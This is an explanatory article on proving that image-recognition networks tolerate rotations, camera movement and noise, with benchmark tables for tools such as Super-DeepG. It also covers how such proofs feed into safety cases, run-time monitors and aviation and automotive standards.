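In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) kept DeepG's single lines but calculated them much faster. They work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, and want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. Their tool, Super-DeepG, changes two of the steps.

The best line below the samples must touch at least one of them, because otherwise it could move up and fit better. For rotation, Super-DeepG uses a formula to find the best line through each sample and keeps the best of these, so it doesn't need optimisation software.

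To find the worst dip, it divides the range into *N* equal parts at once instead of splitting it repeatedly. If the range has width *w* and the tolerance is ε, it needs

N ≥ Lw / (2ε)

With a slope of at most 29 per radian and a tolerance of 0.001, a range of 1° is split into about 250 parts. A graphics processor can handle all the parts and pixels in parallel.

The table shows results on 100 test images for each task. The percentages are out of all 100, including images the network mislabelled from the start.

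| Task | Correct before the change | Certified by DeepG | Certified by Super-DeepG | DeepG, seconds per image | Super-DeepG, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, rotation up to ±30° | 98% | 98% | 98% | 210.72 | 0.40 |
| Digits, shift up to ±1 pixel | 99% | 98% | 98% | 460.93 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to ±10° | 74% | 65% | 65% | 2,389.70 | 7.58 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling up to ±1% | 79% | 69% | 75% | 248.13 | 0.83 |

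For rotated digits, Super-DeepG was more than 500 times faster than DeepG. Part of the speedup comes from the hardware, because DeepG can't use a graphics processor and ran on an ordinary processor. But Super-DeepG can use a graphics processor because of its formulas.

Cohen and colleagues also tested a TinyImageNet classifier that had not been trained to handle rotation. It labelled 59 per cent of the unrotated images correctly, and Super-DeepG certified 18 per cent for rotations of up to 5° either way, taking 3.73 seconds per image. The test used 100 images, so the true share could be from about 11 to 27 per cent. Another TinyImageNet network, trained to make such proofs easier, did no better. Super-DeepG certified 13 per cent of its test images for the same rotations, and the network labelled only 26 per cent of the unrotated ones correctly.

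### Splitting the range

Engineers can also divide the range of angles into pieces and prove invariance for each piece separately. Super-DeepG certified 86 per cent of the digits when it divided the range of ±30° into 6° pieces, and 98 per cent when it used 1° pieces. Those 98 per cent were all the digits the network had labelled correctly.

Short pieces help because a short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight. Halving the width of a piece reduces the gap between the curve and the best line to about a quarter. With 1° pieces, Super-DeepG could also use 250 parts within each piece instead of the 14,500 used with 6° pieces, so the run took less time. With 6° pieces, the two-line method was more precise than Super-DeepG, at 91 per cent to 86, but finer splitting raised Super-DeepG's precision above 91 per cent.

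Splitting the range can't make up for an enclosure that is loose for other reasons. FGV, an older tool, bounds each operation in the rotation formula separately, including the cosine, the sine and the blending. Cohen and colleagues ran it on the CIFAR-10 network in the table, with the range divided into as many as ten million pieces. It never certified more than 23 per cent of the images, compared with Super-DeepG's 65 per cent. FGV is much faster on digit networks trained for it, at 0.002 seconds per image.

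Each added parameter also multiplies the number of pieces. The shift test used ten pieces in each direction, so it needed 100 proofs per image. Using ten pieces for each of a camera's six position and orientation parameters would require a million per image.

### From a camera's pose to limits on pixels

Rotating a picture matches only one camera movement, a roll. For the others, Durand and colleagues use homographies, the formulas that connect two views of the same flat surface. If a camera turns and moves, the homography is

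H = K (R − t nᵀ / d) K⁻¹

*K* holds the focal length and the centre of the picture, *R* describes the camera's rotation and *t* its movement. The surface faces in direction *n*, at distance *d* from the camera. Multiplying a position in one view by *H* gives three numbers. Dividing the first two by the third produces perspective and gives the position in the other view.

If the camera only turns, *t* is zero and the surface drops out of the formula, so the scene doesn't have to be flat. Suppose the camera yaws by an angle ψ. The pixel in column *u* of the new picture then takes its value from column

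u₀ = c + f · (f sin ψ + (u − c) cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − (u − c) sin ψ)

of the original, where *f* is the focal length and *c* is the central column. A similar formula gives the row. At the centre, where *u* = *c*, the difference between the columns is *f* tan ψ, the shift calculated earlier for a loose camera bracket.

The rest works as it does for rotation. Blending turns the position into a pixel value, and Durand and colleagues enclose the resulting curve with up to two lines on each side, using an improved version of the method by Batten and colleagues. They also have to check that the denominator can't reach zero, because the slope would then be unbounded and the last two steps would fail. In their tests, this could happen only for turns of 72° or more.

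They certified fewer digits as the range of yaw grew:

| Yaw, from 0 to | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 76% | 68% | 57% | 41% | 25% | 0% |

This decline has two possible causes. Larger turns may actually change the label more often, but they also bend the pixel curves more, which makes the enclosure looser. Durand and colleagues say the usual remedy is to split the range, and Super-DeepG's results suggest this could help. The angles are also somewhat arbitrary. Images of handwritten digits have no associated camera, so the researchers chose a focal length that made the changes look reasonable.

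They certified nothing for traffic signs. They tested six kinds of movement on 100 images, and 178 of the checks ran out of time. The network came from the verification competitions, where the 2026 winner also failed to prove any traffic-sign property, even for simple noise. The failure may therefore have more to do with that network than with traffic signs.

### The runway classifier

Durand and colleagues also trained a small network to tell pilots whether a runway is visible. To keep the proofs feasible, they shrank the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels. They also left out pictures with a tiny but visible runway, which made the task easier. The network labelled 594 of 656 test pictures correctly. They then tried to certify correctly labelled pictures, and succeeded for 16 per cent when the camera moved by up to 10 cm and for 1 per cent when it turned by up to 1°.

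The training used no special method for robustness, but it did include data augmentation, with random rotations of up to 10° and changes in perspective. Augmentation well beyond 1° still left almost every picture without a proof. It may nevertheless have made real failures rarer, as it did for the shifted digits in the DeepG experiment.

The result for 10 cm is surprisingly low. If a 32-pixel picture covers 40° from side to side, moving the camera 10 cm sideways shifts a runway 100 metres away by only about a twentieth of a pixel. The method may partly explain the result, because it moves every line by at least the tolerance, which was 0.01 in the tests on digits and traffic signs. With the same setting, the runway network would also have to tolerate noise of about 0.01 in every pixel to be certified, however little the camera moves. Trying many small movements on the uncertified pictures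 would show how many have real failures.

### What the proofs assume

All these proofs concern pictures that software makes from one photograph. A camera that really turned would record the scene afresh, with its own noise and blur, and new parts of the scene would come into view at the edge. The software has to invent those parts, which is called padding. Durand and colleagues compared several kinds on CIFAR-10 images:

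| Padding | Certified, yaw up to 2.5° | Certified, yaw up to 5° |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 34% | 7% |
| Grey | 33% | 7% |
| Repeat the edge pixels | 42% | 8% |
| Mirror the picture | 42% | 9% |
| Wrap around | 35% | 7% |

Black borders look unlike ordinary photographs, which may explain why they did worse than mirrored ones. None of the five border types reproduces what a camera would capture, so a proof that uses mirrored borders doesn't cover a cyclist coming into view at the edge of the image.

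If the camera changes position, the proofs also require a flat scene with nothing in front of it, which rules out a street with parked vans. One alternative is to scan the whole scene in three dimensions. Kaulen and colleagues describe competition problems built from indoor scans of this kind, in which a network assigns each object one of 20 labels. The camera movements were tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025°, whereas a bracket that holds a camera to within 0.1° allows turns 400 times as large.

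As with noise, each proof covers only the altered versions of one photograph, which the network has to label correctly to begin with.

Finally, the guarantee depends on the code being correct. In April 2026, Durand and colleagues listed corrections to their code for the piecewise method, including a term missing from the slope limit. If the slope limit is too low, the software may not shift the lines far enough, and an image could be certified despite a failure that the enclosure leaves out. Super-DeepG takes its slope limits from the code by Batten and colleagues, which Durand and colleagues reimplemented, so it is worth checking whether the same omission affects Super-DeepG.

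### Guarantees from random sampling

Randomised smoothing offers a weaker guarantee but works with much larger networks. Engineers run the network on many randomly transformed copies of an image and take the most common label, instead of analysing the network itself. The guarantee applies to this voting system, not to the network on its own.

Suppose the software rotates each copy by a random angle from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the winning label gets at least a share *p* of the votes in the long run. If someone turns the original picture by a fixed angle first, the bell curve of total angles slides along by that amount. As long as *p* is above one half, the winner can't change for any turn smaller than

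σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 10° and *p* = 0.9, this gives 12.8°.

The guarantee is only probabilistic because the software has to estimate *p* from a sample. If all of 1,000 copies get the same label, *p* is at least 0.993 with 99.9 per cent confidence. This gives a range of about 24.6° either way, with the same confidence.

The formula assumes that rotating a picture twice is the same as rotating it once by the total angle. In real software it isn't, because each rotation blends the pixels again. *TSS* (2020) gives this interpolation error as the reason rotation is hard to certify by smoothing. Other changes are easier in this respect, such as brightness, where adding 0.1 twice is the same as adding 0.2, provided no pixel reaches its maximum.

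*Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reported certifying rotations of up to 30° in either direction for half of the inputs from Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes. The deterministic result for TinyImageNet, 18 per cent at 5°, looks poor by comparison, although the tasks and networks differ. *GSmooth* (2022) calls the performance of deterministic methods on realistic images unsatisfactory, but also notes that earlier smoothing methods covered only simple transformations that are easy to analyse.

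Smoothing needs suitable training too. *General Lipschitz* (2023), a method for changes such as contrast, starts by training the network on examples with the same kind of change, which took 3 to 18 hours on one graphics processor. For smoothing, it used up to 1,000 copies of each image. With only 33 milliseconds between camera frames, the network would have to process most of those copies in parallel. Cohen and colleagues rejected smoothing for their work on aircraft because they require guarantees that are certain.

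### Networks that steer by what they see

If a network steers a car from camera images, each action, unlike a classifier's answer, affects the next image because it changes the car's position. Engineers then want to prove that the car stays within safe limits over many steps.

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) extended DeepG to this problem by dividing the picture into objects and giving each its own transformation. One example is Acrobot, a simulated machine with two linked arms. The first arm rotates about a fixed point, and the second rotates and moves with the end of the first. If the first arm's angle is between 45° and 50° and the second's is between 10° and 13°, DeepG can calculate lines that enclose every pixel of each arm.

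The method then puts the objects back together. Each one has a mask *m*, which is 1 where the object covers the picture and 0 elsewhere. For a single object in front of a background, each pixel is

(1 − m) · background + m · object

Unlike the homography proofs, this method can handle scenes where objects in front cover those behind. The limits on the pixels give limits on the controller's action, and then on the arms' next position and speed. Repeating the calculation gives limits for later steps.

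Estornell and colleagues tested it on three simulated machines whose controllers take images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. Calculating the limits for one such image took 4 seconds for a pendulum, 17 for a pole balanced on a cart and 26 for Acrobot. The limits were useful for several steps ahead but grew looser with each step, most of all for Acrobot's second arm. Some loosening is hard to avoid, because each step starts from the enclosure the previous step produced. If the enclosure's width grew by 10 per cent at every step, it would be 2.6 times as wide after ten steps.

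The method needs exact knowledge of how the machine moves and of how each object's appearance depends on its position. This knowledge is available in a simulator but not on a real street. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that real use would need further guarantees about the difference between the simulation and the world.

Other researchers replace the camera with a network that generates a picture from the machine's position and speed, which a verifier can analyse together with the controller. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), a wide range of positions led to a wide range of pictures and then to loose limits on the controller's actions, so the method uses those actions to guide how it splits the range. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) gives the generator extra inputs, so that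 one position can produce many pictures, and calculates limits that cover them all. It also divides the possible starting positions into cells and searches each one for both a failure and a proof.

Such generators avoid the need to describe every object by hand, but they add another trained network with uncertain behaviour. If a real camera records glare or a shadow that the generator never produces, the proof doesn't cover the controller's response to it.

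## Using the results in a safety argument

A proof that a network tolerates noise covers only the network, but accidents involve the whole system. To use the proof as evidence of safety, engineers have to relate it to the sensors that supply the network's input and the software that acts on its output.

### A contract between the sensors and the network

Cheng and colleagues describe a perturbation bound as a "formal interface" between the sensors and the network. The network's developers prove that its output stays acceptable whenever the total sensor error is below the bound, and the sensor designers commit to keeping the error below it. Each team can then change its part without repeating the other's work, as long as the bound still exceeds the error.

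The game-playing agent, which takes 27 distance readings as input, had a bound of 0.154 for one action at α = 1.1. If all the sensors can be wrong at once, each may err by at most 0.154 / 27, or about 0.006. At α = 1.7 the bound was 1.273, which allows about 0.047 per sensor. But this looser contract applies only when the winning action is at least 1.7 times as probable as any other, so the system needs another safeguard for closer decisions. Both bounds guarantee only that the action stays among the top two, so a contract that the chosen action won't change needs a separate bound, which may be smaller.

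Sensor designers can rarely guarantee a maximum error, because random noise is occasionally large. Suppose the noise in each pixel follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.002, and the network is proven to tolerate errors of up to 0.01 per pixel. A given pixel exceeds that limit less than once in a million pictures. With 10,000 pixels, however, at least one exceeds it in about 0.6 per cent of pictures, or every six seconds at 30 frames per second. If the standard deviation were 0.00125, this would happen about once in 85 years of continuous driving, provided the bell curve is accurate for errors that large. The network may still label a picture correctly when the noise exceeds the limit, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

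A noise limit also doesn't describe every sensor problem. Rueß and Burton mention lens flare, which distorts video images, and manhole covers, which cause false radar reflections.

### A contract between the network and the brake

Rueß and Burton derive the requirement on the network by working backwards from the safe states of the whole system. Let *S* be the set of safe states, and let wp(controller)(S) be the set of perception outputs for which the controller keeps the car in *S*. (The letters stand for "weakest precondition".) The network then has to satisfy

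perception(x) ∈ wp(controller)(S) for every x in S

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards a stationary cyclist. If it slows by 8 metres per second every second, it needs about 14.1 metres to stop, plus 1.5 metres if the brakes take a tenth of a second to respond. If the controller brakes when the reported distance falls below 18 metres, the car stops in time as long as the network overestimates the distance by no more than about 2.4 metres. Engineers can then test whether the overestimate stays below 2.4 metres under the expected noise and camera movement, or try to prove that it does.

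If engineers replace the controller, the old evidence about the network remains sufficient as long as the new controller accepts every perception output that the old one did. A new controller that brakes at 20 metres meets this condition, but one that brakes at 17 metres tolerates an overestimate of only 1.4 metres, so engineers would need new evidence about the network. Rueß and Burton print the condition the wrong way round, which would approve the 17-metre controller and reject the 20-metre one. They also caution that the approach needs further development and trials on realistic systems.

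### From a perception fault to an accident

Not every perception fault causes an accident. Rueß and Burton call the perception unit faulty if it violates its specification, and say that the system fails if it acts unsafely. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(Failure | Faulty) · P(Faulty) = P(Faulty | Failure) · P(Failure)

If a perception fault is the only possible cause of failure, P(Faulty | Failure) is 1, which leaves

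P(Failure) = P(Failure | Faulty) · P(Faulty)

Suppose the perception unit violates its specification in 1 of every 1,000 encounters with a cyclist, and 1 in 50 of these faults leads to a collision. The probability of a collision is then 1 in 50,000 per encounter.

The formula assumes that the specification is complete and that everything else, including the brakes and the controller, works perfectly. If perception faults are present in only 80 per cent of collisions, the true probability in this example is 1 in 40,000.

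Resilience and invariance can affect both factors. Suppose the brake again needs detections in at least three of five frames, and the network misses the cyclist in 10 per cent of frames. The brake fails in about 0.9 per cent of encounters if the misses are independent, but in 10 per cent if an invariant network repeats its errors across shifted frames. Invariance therefore improves safety here only if it makes the network miss cyclists much less often.

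Engineers break the probability down in this way partly because they can't measure very small probabilities directly. Rueß and Burton give an example target of less than one hazardous behaviour in 10^9 units of operating time. If the unit is an hour, showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion hours (roughly 340,000 years) of driving without a hazardous event.

### Whether analysing the network helps at all

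Rueß and Burton say that there are plenty of methods for analysing networks, but that many are of questionable relevance to safety, especially when the network's effect on the surrounding system is unclear. One of their examples is adversarial analysis, the deliberate search for damaging inputs. A resilience test that counts changed labels would treat all label errors alike, even if they differ in their consequences. If a braking system responds to cyclists and pedestrians in the same way, noise that makes the network confuse the two does no harm, but noise that makes it label a cyclist as a road sign could be fatal.

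They nevertheless define the goal of network analysis as reducing uncertainty about whether the network has the desired properties. A proof can reduce this uncertainty before anyone knows how the whole system will behave, because it rules out some of the network's possible behaviour. To use the proof as evidence of safety, engineers have to show that the behaviour it rules out could have contributed to an accident.

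They can do this in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Rueß and Burton favour a method called eliminative induction, which looks for reasons to doubt the argument and tries to remove them one at a time. For a proof that a network tolerates camera noise, these might include:

| Possible doubt | Evidence that could remove it |
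|---|---|
| The camera is noisier than the proof assumes | Measurements from the camera in heat, cold and darkness |
| The verifier contains a programming error | A second program that checks the proof |
| The car's computer rounds numbers differently | A proof that allows for the rounding on that computer |
| The test photographs don't represent real roads | Photographs sampled from the operational design domain |
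| Engineers have retrained the network since the proof | A new proof for the current version |

Some researchers also calculate an overall confidence in such arguments. Rueß and Burton warn that these calculations can give implausible results and see no justification for relying on them without strong evidence that they are trustworthy.

### A bound on the error rate

Suppose engineers can show that 70 per cent of the inputs a network receives in use lie in verified regions, where its error rate is at most 0.1 per cent. On the other 30 per cent, its error rate is at most 2 per cent. The total error rate is then at most

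0.70 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 2% = 0.07% + 0.60% = 0.67%

The unverified inputs account for about 90 per cent of this total. Eliminating every error in the verified regions would lower the bound only to 0.60 per cent, while halving the error rate on the unverified inputs would lower it to 0.37 per cent. Extending the verified regions to cover 90 per cent of inputs would lower the bound to 0.29 per cent, if the two error limits stayed the same.

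Each of the three input figures needs its own evidence. The 0.1 per cent has to come from labelled examples, not from the proofs. About 150 independent tests without an error would support the 2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If the 70 per cent comes from a sample of 1,000 inputs, the true share could plausibly be as low as 67.6 per cent, which raises the bound to 0.72 per cent. If each figure has a 5 per cent chance of being too optimistic, the chance that at least one of them is could be as high as 15 per cent.

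A verified share of 70 per cent is also hard to reach for camera images, because proofs for stored photographs cover hardly any new ones. Durand and colleagues certified 16 per cent of their runway pictures for 10 cm movements. With that verified share, the bound would be 1.7 per cent, only slightly below the 2 per cent for unverified inputs. A share of 70 per cent is more realistic for a network with only a few inputs, such as one that helps aircraft avoid collisions.

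### Weighting errors by how often inputs occur

Reliability engineers extend this calculation to many groups of inputs, or cells. They estimate how often inputs from each cell occur in use, a set of frequencies called the operational profile. In each cell, they take sample inputs and estimate the share of nearby inputs that the network gets wrong, using proofs where possible and tests elsewhere. If pᵢ is the frequency of cell *i* and eᵢ is the error rate in it, the overall error rate is

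p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₙeₙ

A network can therefore be unreliable in one region and reliable in another without any change to its resilience. The table gives an invented example:

| Conditions | Error rate | Share of driving, mild region | Adds to total | Share of driving, snowy region | Adds to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | 0.05% | 80% | 0.04% | 64% | 0.03% |
| Night | 0.4% | 15% | 0.06% | 15% | 0.06% |
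| Snow | 5% | 4% | 0.20% | 20% | 1.00% |
| Low sun | 10% | 1% | 0.10% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Total | | 100% | 0.40% | 100% | 1.19% |

This weighting partly answers the doubts about adversarial analysis. A noise pattern that fools the network but almost never occurs by chance adds little to the total. (This doesn't help against an attacker who chooses the noise on purpose.)

Describing real conditions takes far more than four cells, and Rueß and Burton say that sampling from every combination of features is prohibitively expensive for many applications. Some cells will therefore contain no data, and a cautious engineer might assume that the network is always wrong there. If such cells make up 1 per cent of driving in the mild region, this assumption raises the total from 0.40 to about 1.4 per cent.

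Rare conditions are also easy to underrate. Rueß and Burton mention a fatal crash of a self-driving car that involved a white truck, a brightly lit sky, and the truck's height and angle relative to the car. If each factor occurred independently in 1 per cent of situations, all four would coincide in one situation in 100 million. The formula gives such a cell almost no weight, so engineers also have to consider how much harm an error would cause.

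### Monitoring the network in use

While the system is operating, a run-time monitor can flag inputs outside the region where engineers have evidence about the network, so that the system relies less on the network's output. Ideally it would flag every input outside the verified region, but for a camera that would be almost every frame. Most monitors therefore use a looser test of whether the input resembles the training data.

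Rueß and Burton describe several such checks. One measures the distance from the input to the nearest training example, so it assigns no uncertainty to the training examples, even those the network gets wrong. Another compares the network units active for the new input with those active during training. Monitors can also use physical laws, for instance to reject an output in which a cyclist moves ten metres between two frames.

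*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) considers a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from a camera image. The network has to work for sideways offsets of up to 10 metres and turns of up to 15° in either direction, and it should reject images outside this range. Defining the range makes the network easier to test, but someone still has to show that it detects when the aircraft is outside the range.

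If a monitor catches 90 per cent of the errors on unverified inputs, the bound on undetected errors falls from 0.67 per cent to 0.07% + 0.06% = 0.13%. But if the monitor also flags 5 per cent of the correct outputs on these inputs, it raises a false alarm on about 1.5 per cent of all inputs. At 30 frames per second, this is one false alarm every 2.3 seconds, far too often for each one to trigger an emergency stop.

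The system's response to an alarm is therefore important. In a Simplex architecture, a decision module switches from the network to a simpler control channel that engineers have already shown to be safe. If they can build the monitor, the switch and the safe channel with traditional methods, safety no longer depends on the network. This approach is harder to apply to an emergency brake, because both braking and not braking can cause an accident. Rueß and Burton suggest that an uncertain system could first gather more information, for example from additional sensors, but it may have little time to do so.

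### International standards for robustness

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks in general. ISO/IEC (2021) describes a six-step process: state the goals, plan the tests, run them, analyse the results, interpret them and decide whether the network meets the goals. It describes the assessment as case-specific, so developers have to choose their own measures and thresholds.

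ISO/IEC (2023), the second part, sets out how to use proofs. Anyone who wants to prove that a network still performs well with noisy inputs must state a stability property, which specifies how far the output stays the same over a given set of inputs, and describe those inputs with clearly defined attributes. For a face detector, each face might have to measure at least 40 by 40 pixels.

The standard defines sensitivity, separately from stability, as how much the output varies when the input changes. A note to this definition mistakenly describes a more sensitive network as less likely to respond to informative changes. The 2022 draft correctly described it as more likely to respond.

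ISO/IEC is also preparing a third part, on statistical methods. Voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, but no final version had appeared by June.

### The EU AI Act and aviation

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of robustness and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, but it sets no numerical tolerance. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

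The Act affects aircraft and cars mainly by amending their existing safety laws. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also published a draft of more detailed guidance for ten weeks of consultation. The draft covers more kinds of AI than the 2024 version, as well as systems that operate with little or no human intervention.

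EASA (2026) suggests questions that aviation authorities could ask developers, including how they verify robustness, whether their evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases, and how that evidence relates to the safety assessment. Authorities should also ask how operators will detect a fall in performance or a change in the data after the system enters service. The effort should be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the system.

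In 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap for assuring the safety of AI. Durand and colleagues followed its recommendations and EASA's when they chose a low-risk example, a runway classifier that advises the pilot instead of flying the aircraft.

European and American engineers are also writing a joint standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, the standards bodies responsible, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), aimed to publish it in June 2026. It was still in development in June 2026, according to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). EUROCAE's web page for the working group, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

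### Road vehicles

The main safety standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, deals with hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken circuit or a programming error. A neural network may fail to recognise a cyclist in a rain cape without having either fault. Rueß and Burton argue that the standard can't readily be applied to AI, because it relies on a complete specification of correct behaviour before the system enters service.

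ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate. It requires engineers to reduce the risk from known unsafe situations and to look for unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts the approach of both standards to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, not a full international standard.

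UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case but does not set a minimum level of performance. A manufacturer could therefore include a proof of resilience as evidence, but would have to justify the chosen tolerance and explain what protects the vehicle when an input falls outside it.
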